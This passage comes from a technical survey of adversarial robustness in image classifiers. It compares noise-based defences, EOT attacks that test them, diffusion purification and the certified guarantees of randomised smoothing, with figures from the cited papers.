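Noise also helped larger networks, raising the robust accuracy of a single ResNet44 from 48.9% to 51.8%. On CIFAR-100, five noisy ResNet20s together reached 27.8%, compared with 23.2% for one plain ResNet20. The best CIFAR-10 result came from combining two noisy ResNet110s with a noisy wide ResNet, which correctly classified 57.94% of images under the 20-step attack and 85.62% of clean images. In 2019 that robust accuracy beat the record of 56.61%, held by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy.

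A stronger attack lowered the figures within a year. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that minimises the perturbation and a random search that needs no gradients. A network fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. The accuracy of the ensemble of five noisy ResNet20s fell from the reported 51.48% to 45.56%. Some of that drop may be luck, because each additional attack draws new noise and so has another chance to succeed. The strongest single attack left accuracy at 48.8%. Croce and Hein did not test a plain ResNet20, so it is unclear how much of the noise's advantage survives AutoAttack. TRADES also fell, to 53.1%, while another adversarially trained network in the same comparison kept 59.5%.

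Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, trained the ensembles again and found smaller gains. (Wang is the same Bao Wang.) Under a similar 20-step attack, noise raised a ResNet20's accuracy from 46.7% to 49.0%, and five noisy networks reached 50.3%, with a clean accuracy of 80.6% instead of 82.5%. Two noisy ResNet20s did better on clean images than a plain ResNet34 with almost the same number of weights (80.1% versus 77.8%). Under the 20-step attack they did slightly worse (49.4% versus 49.9%), so the deeper network resisted that attack as well as noise and averaging did.

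### Noise, dropout and smoothing in one equation

Bao Wang and colleagues chose the diffusion term because it smooths. A second group asked which equations could describe a network at all. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *An Axiomatized PDE Model of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the last layer f and consider the operation that turns it into the full network. (The first author here is Tangjun Wang. Zuoqiang Shi worked on both papers.) They require this operation to have six properties:

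- Comparison: if one last layer gives scores at least as high as another's everywhere, so does the network built on it.
- Markov property: each stage depends only on the output of the stage next to it.
- Linearity: mixing two last layers and then adding the feature extractor gives the same result as mixing the two complete networks. Constant functions stay constant.
- Locality: over a very short time, the change at a point depends only on the function's derivatives there.
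- Regularity in space: shifting the function before or after a short evolution makes little difference.
- Regularity in time: the function does not change abruptly.

Under these assumptions, the scores must solve a convection-diffusion equation. The proof first uses regularity to show that the function has a well-defined rate of change. Comparison and locality then rule out any dependence on third or higher derivatives. If two functions agree at a point up to second order, adding a tiny multiple of ‖x‖² to the first puts it above the second nearby, so its rate of change must be at least as large. Swapping the functions gives the reverse inequality, so the two rates are equal. Linearity leaves a first-order term and a second-order term, and comparison ensures that the second-order term spreads values out rather than concentrating them.

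This restricts the possible equations without showing that diffusion is desirable. An ordinary ResNet satisfies all six conditions with a diffusion term of zero. The equation is still useful for comparing methods, because each has its own diffusion term:

| Method | Diffusion | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | none | nowhere |
| Gaussian noise in every block | equal in all directions | throughout the network |
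| Randomised smoothing | equal in all directions | at the input only |
| Dropout | depends on the size of each block's correction | throughout the network |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units. In the version that Tangjun Wang and colleagues analyse, each coordinate of a block's correction is kept with probability p and then divided by p, so that the average is unchanged. A coordinate with correction F_i then has variance F_i²(1 − p)/p, so the diffusion is stronger where a block moves the data further and zero where it leaves them in place. However, their formula omits a factor of Δt, which would make this diffusion fade away in a network of very many thin blocks, because each correction is so small.

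Randomised smoothing runs the transport equation for the whole network and then the heat equation for one additional unit of time. The equation starts at the last layer and works back to the input, so this final stage corresponds to noise on the image itself. For such a model, with heat equation ∂u/∂t = σ²Δu, Tangjun Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction cannot change within the radius

R = σ(p_A − p_B)/√(2d)

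where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes and d is the dimension. On CIFAR-10 with σ² = 0.2, this is at most 0.0057. The √d comes from the method of proof, which bounds the slope by the average length of the noise vector, even though only the noise along the direction of the perturbation matters. The limit on the slope of a Gaussian average given earlier does not depend on dimension and allows a radius of up to 0.79, about 139 times as large. Randomised smoothing builds its guarantee on bounds of that better kind.

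### Teaching a network the heat equation

Tangjun Wang and colleagues also turned the equation into a training method that needs neither adversarial examples nor noise at prediction time. The network g receives the time t as an additional input channel. Its loss has two parts. The first asks for the correct label at t = 0 and t = 1, and the second, with weight λ, penalises any failure to obey the heat equation:

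(∂g/∂t − σ²Δg)²

Computing Δg exactly would be too expensive, so they estimate it from a single random direction v:

[g(x + hv) + g(x − hv) − 2g(x)]/h²

They set h to 0.1 because training failed to converge with much smaller values. Since v is standard Gaussian, hv is noise with σ = 0.1, which puts the two comparison points about 5.5 away from x. At that distance, the formula in effect compares the network's output on an image with its outputs on two noisy copies, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted, rather than measuring a local second derivative. This makes the method similar to ordinary noise training.

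The tests used ResNet18 and both PGD and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 left an ordinary network with 0% accuracy and the new one with 17.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.5%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, robust accuracy rose from 0.02% to 15.5%. A stronger penalty on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy to 23.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.3%. At that setting, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 24.9%, only one point higher than under AutoAttack, so PGD gave a realistic estimate of robustness.

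These gains are real, since the same architecture starts from zero, but modest. The adversarially trained ResNet20, a smaller network, kept 46% under a 20-step attack. Noise with logit squeezing, which also needs no adversarial examples, kept about 41% under PGD. The radius R does not apply to the trained networks, because it holds for exact solutions of the equation and the penalty only encourages a network to approximate one.

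The same line of work also led to a network that performs the diffusion directly, without random draws. Wang, Bao and Shi (2024), in *Convection-Diffusion Equation*, treat data points as the nodes of a graph and repeatedly move each node's class probabilities towards those of its neighbours. With only 20 labelled papers per class, their network, COIN, classified scientific papers in the Citeseer citation network with 75.8% accuracy, against 72.1% for a standard graph network. This test did not measure resistance to attack.

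### Letting the amount of diffusion vary

Using the same σ for every input is crude, because heavy smoothing that is harmless far from the decision boundary may blur two classes together near it. Yuan and colleagues therefore make σ a function of the position x and the time t. In their network, PDE+, a small extra block after each residual block computes from the current features how much Gaussian noise to add to them.

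PDE+ trains these blocks using altered versions of each image, made with AugMix, which mixes several standard image transformations. The network processes the original with noise and the altered version without it. Each noise block learns to set its σ so that the altered image's features are likely under the Gaussian distribution around the original's features. The noise should then cover changes that preserve an image's meaning.

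Yuan and colleagues tested PDE+ on natural corruptions such as blur, fog and compression, and on changes of visual style, but report no results on adversarial attacks. PDE+ averaged 89.1% accuracy over 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training and 86.2% for AugMix alone, so most of the improvement over ordinary training could have come from AugMix's altered images. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 95.6%. When trained only on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches, PDE+ averaged 30.6%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary training and 26.0% for AugMix.

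A separate comparison supports adapting σ. With fixed diffusion, the best strength varied by corruption. PDE+, without noise on the altered images, beat all six fixed strengths on 16 of 19 corruption types. The noisy ResNet ensembles, which use fixed diffusion, averaged 74.3% across the 15 corruptions, no better than ordinary training. On the most severe corruptions, they did better, with 66.9% against 57.2% for ordinary training.

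None of this necessarily applies to adversarial perturbations. The adaptive design might even give an attacker another target. Because σ depends on the input, a perturbation can change both the features and the amount of noise meant to protect them.

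## Does noise at prediction time stop an attack or only mislead it?

The Feynman-Kac ensembles add noise when they classify an image, as do several other defences that come without a proof. An attack on such a network can fail because no permitted perturbation reliably fools the network, or because one exists but the attack misses it when the noise distorts the gradient it follows. The network is robust only in the first case, and the failure of an attack designed for networks without randomness doesn't show which case applies.

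### Random self-ensembles

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution. On CIFAR-10, the noise has σ = 0.2 at the input and 0.1 in deeper layers. The network trains with fresh noise on each pass. At prediction time, it classifies each image 50 times and averages the probabilities, though ten runs gave almost the same accuracy on clean images. Training with the noise is essential, because adding it to an ordinary network only at prediction time reduced accuracy on clean images to about 20%.

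They give two theoretical reasons for the method. The first is sound. The loss of an average output never exceeds the average loss, so training the single runs also limits the loss of the ensemble. The second is that noise penalises steep slopes in the loss, but the term they derive, (σ²/2)ΔL, is like that of ordinary noise training. It depends on curvature and is zero on a steep, straight slope.

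Liu and colleagues tested the ensemble with the Carlini-Wagner attack, adapted to account for the randomness. At one moderate setting, the ensemble kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for the best other defence in their table and 8.9% for an undefended network. At the strongest setting in that table, it kept 34.8%. Fresh noise may inflate these figures, as it probably did for the Feynman-Kac ensembles under the same attack.

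The average over runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single run under weaker attacks, but less accurate once the average perturbation was longer than about 0.93. Liu and colleagues suggest that most runs were then wrong, so the average was wrong too, while a single run could still be right by luck.

### Noise levels that the network learns

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the amount of noise in each layer. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) changes each entry v_i of a layer's weights, inputs or outputs to

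ṽ_i = v_i + α·η_i, where η_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s

Here s is the standard deviation of the entries themselves. The starting value α = 0.25 therefore means noise a quarter as large as their normal spread. Each layer has its own α, and training updates it by gradient descent with momentum:

∂L/∂α = Σ_i (∂L/∂ṽ_i)·η_i

V ← mV + ∂L/∂α

α ← α − λV

V is a running total of past gradients, m is the momentum and λ is the learning rate. If the noise in a training step lowers the loss, the sum is negative and pushes α up.

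With ordinary training, α shrank below 0.01 in every layer and the network had no resistance to PGD. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, giving the losses on clean and perturbed images equal weight. The noise then stayed large in the early layers, with α reaching 0.77 in one of them. The noise also had to be on while the attack generated the training examples; when it was off, one layer's α rose to 5.9 and clean accuracy fell to 71%.

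The main test used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with noise on the weights. Under seven steps of PGD at 8/255, PNI kept 45.9% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training alone. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher (84.9% against 83.8%). In the same paper's comparison of defences, a random self-ensemble kept 40% accuracy under PGD, far less than one would expect from the Carlini-Wagner results.

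Switching off PNI's noise at prediction time lowered robust accuracy to 31.5%. Without the noise, the learned weights were less robust than those from adversarial training alone, so the whole gain depended on the noise being present during the attack. A ResNet-56, however, kept 41.6% with the noise off, slightly more than the 40.1% from adversarial training alone.

Rakin and colleagues considered whether PNI's robustness came from the noise weakening the attack, and concluded that it mostly did not. PNI showed none of five published warning signs of misleading gradients, and it still outperformed adversarial training when they raised the number of PGD steps to 100. But neither test averaged the gradient over several draws of the noise.

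### Neural stochastic differential equations

A neural stochastic differential equation (neural SDE) follows the same kind of random path as the Feynman-Kac formula, but the strength of its noise can depend on the state:

dh = f(h, t) dt + G(h, t) dB

The state h starts as the image's features, f is a learned network, B is Brownian motion, and G sets the strength of the noise. In *Neural SDE*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried noise of constant size, noise proportional to h, and noise proportional to f, which imitates dropout.

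Their theory follows the gap ε between the states of a clean image and a perturbed one, under the same noise. If f can stretch distances by a factor of at most L and the noise is σh, they prove that the gap eventually shrinks exponentially whenever σ² > 2L. The simplest case is dx = x dt + σx dB, whose solution is

x(t) = x(0)·exp((1 − σ²/2)t + σB(t))

Liu and colleagues print σ² instead of σ²/2 here, but their theorem agrees with the corrected formula. At σ = 2.8, the value they simulate, the typical gap shrinks to about 5% of its original size by t = 1, whereas without noise it would grow by a factor of 2.7.

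This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The *average* of x(t) still grows by 2.7, because a few runs become enormous, and Liu and colleagues average several runs to make a prediction. The theorem also holds for gaps of any size, so the gap between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog would shrink too, and a network that ran for long enough would lose the information in its input. Noise of constant size drops out of the equation for the gap, so the theorem doesn't explain defences that use such noise.

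Dropout-style noise modestly improved accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 81.6% to 83.6% when used in training alone and to 84.6% when also used at prediction time. Liu and colleagues also plot higher accuracy under attack, but their text describes an l∞ attack while the caption gives an l2 limit. They do not report averaging the gradients over several draws of the noise.

### How averaging recovers the gradient

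PGD follows the gradient of the loss, but with a randomised network each gradient belongs to a single draw of the noise. The next draw may give a very different one, so successive steps partly cancel. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), averages the gradient over several draws before each step. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

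∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], where t is a randomly drawn transformation

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is g, and each draw gives g plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has variance ns², and their average has variance s²/n. The typical error of the average is therefore s/√n, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

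PGD in the l∞ norm uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If the errors are Gaussian, the average has the right sign with probability Φ(√n·g/s) for positive g. A wrong sign cancels the benefit of a right one, so a step achieves a share 2Φ(√n·g/s) − 1 of the increase in loss that the true gradient would give. With errors ten times as large as the gradient at every pixel, the results are:

| Draws per step | Typical error ÷ true gradient | Correct signs | Share of the possible increase in loss |
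|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 62% | 25% |
| 25 | 2 | 69% | 38% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% | 95% |

Even single draws of the noise make some progress here, and their errors partly cancel over many steps. A noisy defence can therefore look normal in many tests, because longer attacks and larger perturbations do more damage, even though the noise makes the attack much weaker than it could be.

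The number of draws an attack needs depends on the defence. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which compares several randomised networks, used ten because more brought no significant gain. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that uses random filters, robust accuracy kept falling as the number of draws rose from 5 to 10 to 20. The total drop was about 6 points at 1/255 and about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 6.3 points between 10 and 20 draws, so the attack had not levelled off.

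### Randomised defences under a second test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, wrong or too noisy for an attack to follow. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The attacker in their tests knew the distribution of the noise but not the values it would take at prediction time.

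One of the six was stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off hidden units and tends to keep the most active ones. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. The iterative attack, with ten random draws per step, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Another defence randomised the image before classification. It enlarged a picture 299 pixels wide to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then padded it to 331 with the picture in a random position, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested an attack on a small fixed set of these combinations, under which accuracy on ImageNet was 32.8%, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled new combinations at every step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. They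 counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials, so lucky draws cannot explain the result.

PNI got a second test from Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained networks on ImageNet with and without PNI, using adversarial training in both cases, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. The table gives their results for noise on the weights with one α per layer:

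| Network and perturbation limit | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% | 25 |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% | 25 |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 5 |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% | 5 |

PNI always looked better than the same network without noise under plain PGD, but it was always worse under EOT, as were the other versions of PNI tested. On ResNet-50 at 4/255, a gain of 9.7 points under PGD became a loss of 6.4 under EOT. This fits the earlier result on ResNet-20, where the learned weights did worse than plain adversarial training once the noise was turned off. PNI raised clean accuracy in all four cases, by up to 3.9 points, so the noise was still useful as a regulariser.

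Both papers checked for five warning signs of unreliable gradients, listed by Athalye and colleagues: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with unlimited perturbations sometimes fail, random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, and larger perturbations do no more damage. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case. PNI shows that a defence can pass all five checks even when its gain comes from noisy gradients.

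AutoAttack does not settle the question either. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), it suits deterministic networks because it accepts a perturbation that causes a single error. A randomised network may make that error by chance, so an attacker does better to maximise the average loss. Even with ten draws per gradient, AutoAttack was less effective against random transformation defences than ordinary attacks that used EOT.

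The same study also found that random transformations of the input gave little robustness on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but a substantial amount on CIFAR-10, and that adversarial training increased it further. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes more generally, from attacks on many defences, that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled use for it.

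Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to supply such a principle in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. They note that attacks which average over the noise have often defeated uncertified defences, so they combine random layers with a limit on how far each block can stretch distances. They set this limit at a factor of 2 and claim it also holds for the whole network. The limit on each block isn't enough to establish that, because two such blocks in a row can stretch a distance by a factor of 4.

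### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is harder to test than any of these. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise step by step. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, describe the same procedure for sound. It has three steps:

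1. Shrink the input slightly and add Gaussian noise z, up to a chosen time t* in the diffusion process: x(t*) = √ā·x + √(1 − ā)·z. The number ā falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. At each step, a network estimates the noise still present and removes part of it, and all but the last step usually add a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

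The noise added in the first step does not completely hide the perturbation. With ā = 0.9 and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, as is common for diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 relative to the shrunken image, or about 0.17 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation at each pixel. But as with noise training, only the noise along the direction of the attack matters, and a CIFAR-10 perturbation can be about ten standard deviations long in that direction. Someone who knew both the clean and the perturbed image could almost always tell which one the noise had been added to. Purification therefore depends on the second step, where the model has to treat the perturbation as something that real images do not contain.

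Earlier purifiers built on other generative models show how this can fail. PixelDefend, which moved each image towards a more probable one, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9%. For Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one its generator can produce, they found misclassified images of handwritten digits among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. Their attack on the actual, imperfect purifier succeeded only 45% of the time.

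An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to work back through the whole denoising chain, which causes several difficulties:

- **Memory.** Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, and with a large network and many steps these may not fit in memory. Wu and colleagues use the adjoint method, which recomputes the path by solving a second differential equation. The recomputation must follow the same noise as the original run, and numerical errors can make the two paths differ.
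- **Scale.** The chain rule multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each of 100 steps enlarges the gradient by 5%, the total factor is about 130. If each shrinks it by 5%, only 0.6% remains.
- **Shortcuts.** An attacker can run the purifier normally but treat it as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This was enough to break PixelDefend, but if it fails on another purifier, the approximation may be to blame.
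- **Randomness.** EOT requires the entire calculation again for every draw. With 100 denoising steps, 20 draws and 100 attack steps, a single image needs 200,000 passes through the denoising network, and as many again for the gradients.

An error in any of these makes the defence look stronger. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust merely because attacking it takes ten times as long.

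Wu and colleagues computed full gradients through the chain and also tested EOT. On spoken commands, they report up to 20 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training. Purifying the sound wave directly worked better than purifying its spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. (Diffusion models can also serve as denoisers inside a certified vote, where the guarantee does not depend on how well anyone attacks them.)

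*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that even PGD with EOT does not measure a purifier's worst case. The attack optimises a perturbation against the average over many noise draws, but the purifier then uses a new draw. Perturbations computed for different fixed draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and averaged gradients matched hardly any better. The paper concludes that EOT is closer to a transfer attack than to an attack with the true gradient.

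This matters less if the attacker cannot know the next draw. Such an attacker has to choose one perturbation that works on as many draws as possible, and averaging is a reasonable way to look for it. In that case, the low correlation suggests that fresh noise gives some real protection, but only against an attacker who has a single try.

### When the gain is real

Some randomised networks hold up under EOT. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a network with noisy features on which attacks using averaged gradients did no more damage than ordinary PGD. Its robust accuracy remained stable under 1,000 attack steps and ten restarts, and attacks without gradients were weaker. Averaging doesn't help an attack if a single draw of the noise already gives a good gradient. These results support the measured accuracy, but showing that the noise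 produced it requires a comparison with the same network without noise.

The case for noise is stronger when the attacker sees only the network's outputs and must estimate gradients by querying it. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tests attackers who repeat every query 5 or 10 times and average the answers. Averaging weakened the defence even when the total stayed at 1,000 queries, but the noise still helped, including in tests that allowed 5 or 10 times as many queries. The noise forces the attacker to use queries on averaging, but it also reduces clean accuracy.

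Whether a gain in robustness counts as real also depends on whether the system answers from one random draw or from the average of many. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which purifies images with a long series of small random steps, argues that tests should treat the average over all draws as the classifier. That average is a fixed function, so an attack succeeds only if it changes the average answer. A test needs enough draws to estimate the average, and the paper notes that earlier tests used either one or about 10 to 30.

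Take an imaginary defence under attack. It classifies half of the perturbed images correctly in 90% of draws and the other half in 30%, and its errors on each image always go to the same wrong class. Its robust accuracy could be any of these:

| How the test counts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One draw per image | 60% |
| Majority vote over very many draws | 50% |
| The attack succeeds if any of ten draws is wrong | 17% |
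| The attack succeeds only if all ten draws are wrong | 99% |

The third rule suits a login system that allows ten attempts, and the second suits a service that averages before it answers. The fourth is useful for proving that a defence is broken, as Athalye and colleagues did, but it would be very misleading as evidence that one works.

A credible test of a randomised defence therefore has to report:

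- the norm and size of the permitted perturbation, and whether the attacker knows the weights, the distribution of the noise or its actual values;
- the number of draws per gradient step, with results for larger numbers until accuracy stops falling;
- the number of steps and restarts, the loss, and how the attack computed its gradients, including any approximation;
- whether the system returns one draw or an average, and over how many draws;
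- how many times the attacker may query the system or resubmit the same image, and how many errors count as a success;
- the accuracy of the same network trained without noise, under an equally strong attack.

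## How does randomised smoothing turn noise into a guarantee?

However thorough an attack is, its failure doesn't prove that a noisy network is robust. Randomised smoothing supplies a proof, and it does so by changing which function counts as the classifier. Take any base classifier f that returns one class for each input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of the input:

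g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + σZ) = c)

Z is standard Gaussian noise, as before, and the probability is the vote share of class c at x. These shares are exact probabilities over all possible noise, so g is a fixed function. An attacker can therefore change its prediction only by changing the vote shares.

The vote shares change little when δ is short compared with σ, because the noisy copies of x and x + δ overlap so much that no function of a single copy can reliably distinguish the two inputs. In 2018 and 2019, three papers used this overlap to prove certified radii, each larger than the last. The random self-ensemble also averages over noise, but it came without a proof.

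### A first bound from privacy research

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took their proof from a field that has little to do with images. Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database. It adds noise to whatever a program computes from the database, so that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised scoring function A is then private if, for every permitted perturbation δ and every set S of outputs,

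P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x + δ) ∈ S) + γ

where small values of β and γ mean strong protection.

The same inequality holds for average scores. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average is the integral over t from 0 to 1 of the probability that the score exceeds t, and the inequality applies at every t. Let s_A be the average score of the top class at x, and s_B that of its strongest rival. A permitted perturbation can lower the first to (s_A − γ)/e^β at worst, and raise the second to e^β·s_B + γ at most. The prediction therefore can't change if

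s_A > e^(2β)·s_B + (1 + e^β)·γ

Lecuyer and colleagues call the defence PixelDP. The noise can be added to the pixels or deeper in the network, as long as no connection carries the clean image around it. The layers before the noise need a limit on how much they can amplify a perturbation, and the noise has to grow in proportion to that limit. The layers after it can be anything, because any further computation on a private output keeps it private. This flexibility let them certify predictions of Inception, a large Google network, on ImageNet, when earlier certified defences had worked only on small networks.

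But the radius is much smaller than it could be. Suppose the top class gets 99% of the votes, its only rival gets 1%, and σ is 0.5. With the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise, which Cohen and colleagues restate in terms of vote shares, the best choice of β and γ certifies a radius of only 0.28. Part of the shortfall arises because the inequality is linear in the probabilities, while the real worst case follows a curve.

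### A larger bound from information theory

Later in 2018, Bai Li and colleagues proved a larger radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018). They used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The family includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, for which the argument is simplest:

1. The KL divergence between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
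2. Applying the same function to both can only reduce the divergence. A classifier is such a function, so the vote shares at the two points differ by no more than this.
3. With shares p_A and p_B for the top two classes, a change of winner requires a divergence of at least −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A·p_B)).

The winner therefore can't change within

R = σ√(−2 log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A·p_B)))

In the example, this radius is 0.90, and choosing the best member of the Rényi family raises it to 0.95. Cohen and colleagues then proved that the example's vote shares guarantee a radius of 1.16, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

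### The worst case is a flat boundary

They prove the guarantee by directly finding the base classifier that would do worst. With two classes, this is the classifier that gives class A the smallest vote share at x + δ, among all those that give it share p at x.

Let S be the region where f returns A. The noisy copies of x have probability p of landing in S. At a point z, the density of the noisy copies of x + δ, divided by the density of the noisy copies of x, is

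exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. A keeps the fewest votes after the shift when S consists of the points where the ratio is lowest. Those points form a half-space H whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The noise along δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so H has probability p around x when its boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ.

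To check that no other region does worse, let k be the ratio on the boundary of H, and compare H with any S that also has probability p around x. The part of S outside H and the part of H outside S have equal probability around x. Call it q. After the shift, the part of S outside H has probability at least kq, because the ratio there is above k. The part of H outside S has probability at most kq. S therefore keeps at least as many votes as H does. (If A's share at x is larger than p, S only gains.)

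The half-space is easy to evaluate after the shift, because the noise is now centred a distance ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary. The share of A at x + δ is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the top class with at least 91% of the votes, and one of length 1 leaves it with at least 63%. The guarantee ends at a length of 1.16.

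The comparison of regions uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Here the distributions are the noisy copies of x and of x + δ. The worst-case base classifier is the one that best detects the shift between them, and even it can't reliably tell the two apart when the shift is small compared with σ. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture of f, its weights or the number of dimensions, and f may even be random.

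Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but that estimate could be badly wrong. For the smoothed classifier, the expression gives a proven minimum for that distance.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a perturbation can take votes from the winner and give them to a single rival. Applying the same lemma to each class shows that the winner keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes, and that the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two meet at

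R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Knowing the runner-up's share can make the guaranteed radius much larger. If the winner has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38. If the other 40% might all belong to one class, the radius is only 0.13. A winner with less than half the votes can also have a positive radius. For example, the radius is 0.26 if the winner has 40% and no other class has more than 10%.

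Salman and colleagues, among others, soon published a more general result. Let ĥ(x) be the average over the noise of any score between 0 and 1. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ

The function Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is 1/σ-Lipschitz. For a vote, the score is 1 when f returns the class and 0 otherwise, so ĥ is the vote share. For the share to fall from p to one half, Φ⁻¹(ĥ) must fall from Φ⁻¹(p) to 0, which requires moving the input a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p). The result also covers classifiers that average their scores over the noise, as PixelDP does.

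This guarantee is stronger than the one given by the constant limit of about 0.4/σ on the slope of a Gaussian average, which would certify a radius of at most 1.25σ even for a unanimous vote. When the share is p, the slope can be at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. At a share of 99%, the limit is 0.027/σ, about a fifteenth of its value at 50%. A nearly unanimous vote can change only slowly at first, so the certified radius grows without limit as p approaches 1.

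### How tight is the bound?

Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares at x alone. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x, but the perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. In the two-class case, this base classifier is the half-space from the proof.

For a base classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. For other base classifiers, the radius can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues give an example much like the sliver described earlier. With σ = 1, their base classifier f returns the wrong class on a band 1.23 wide and the right class everywhere else. From the middle of the band, 54% of noisy copies land outside it, and from anywhere else the share is higher. The smoothed classifier is therefore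 right everywhere, and no perturbation can change its prediction. Yet the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 in the middle, because a flat boundary 0.1 away would also produce a 54% vote share.

To test how closely the certified radius matches a real network's robustness, Cohen and colleagues used PGD with EOT to attack an ImageNet classifier smoothed at σ = 0.25. Among images with a correct, certified prediction, the attack found an error within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17%, and within twice the radius for 53%. So for at least half of these images, the true distance to the decision boundary is less than twice the certified radius. The other 47% may be more robust, or the attack may have missed errors within that distance.

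### From the theorem to an actual image

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure has a noise level σ and a permitted failure probability α, usually 0.001:

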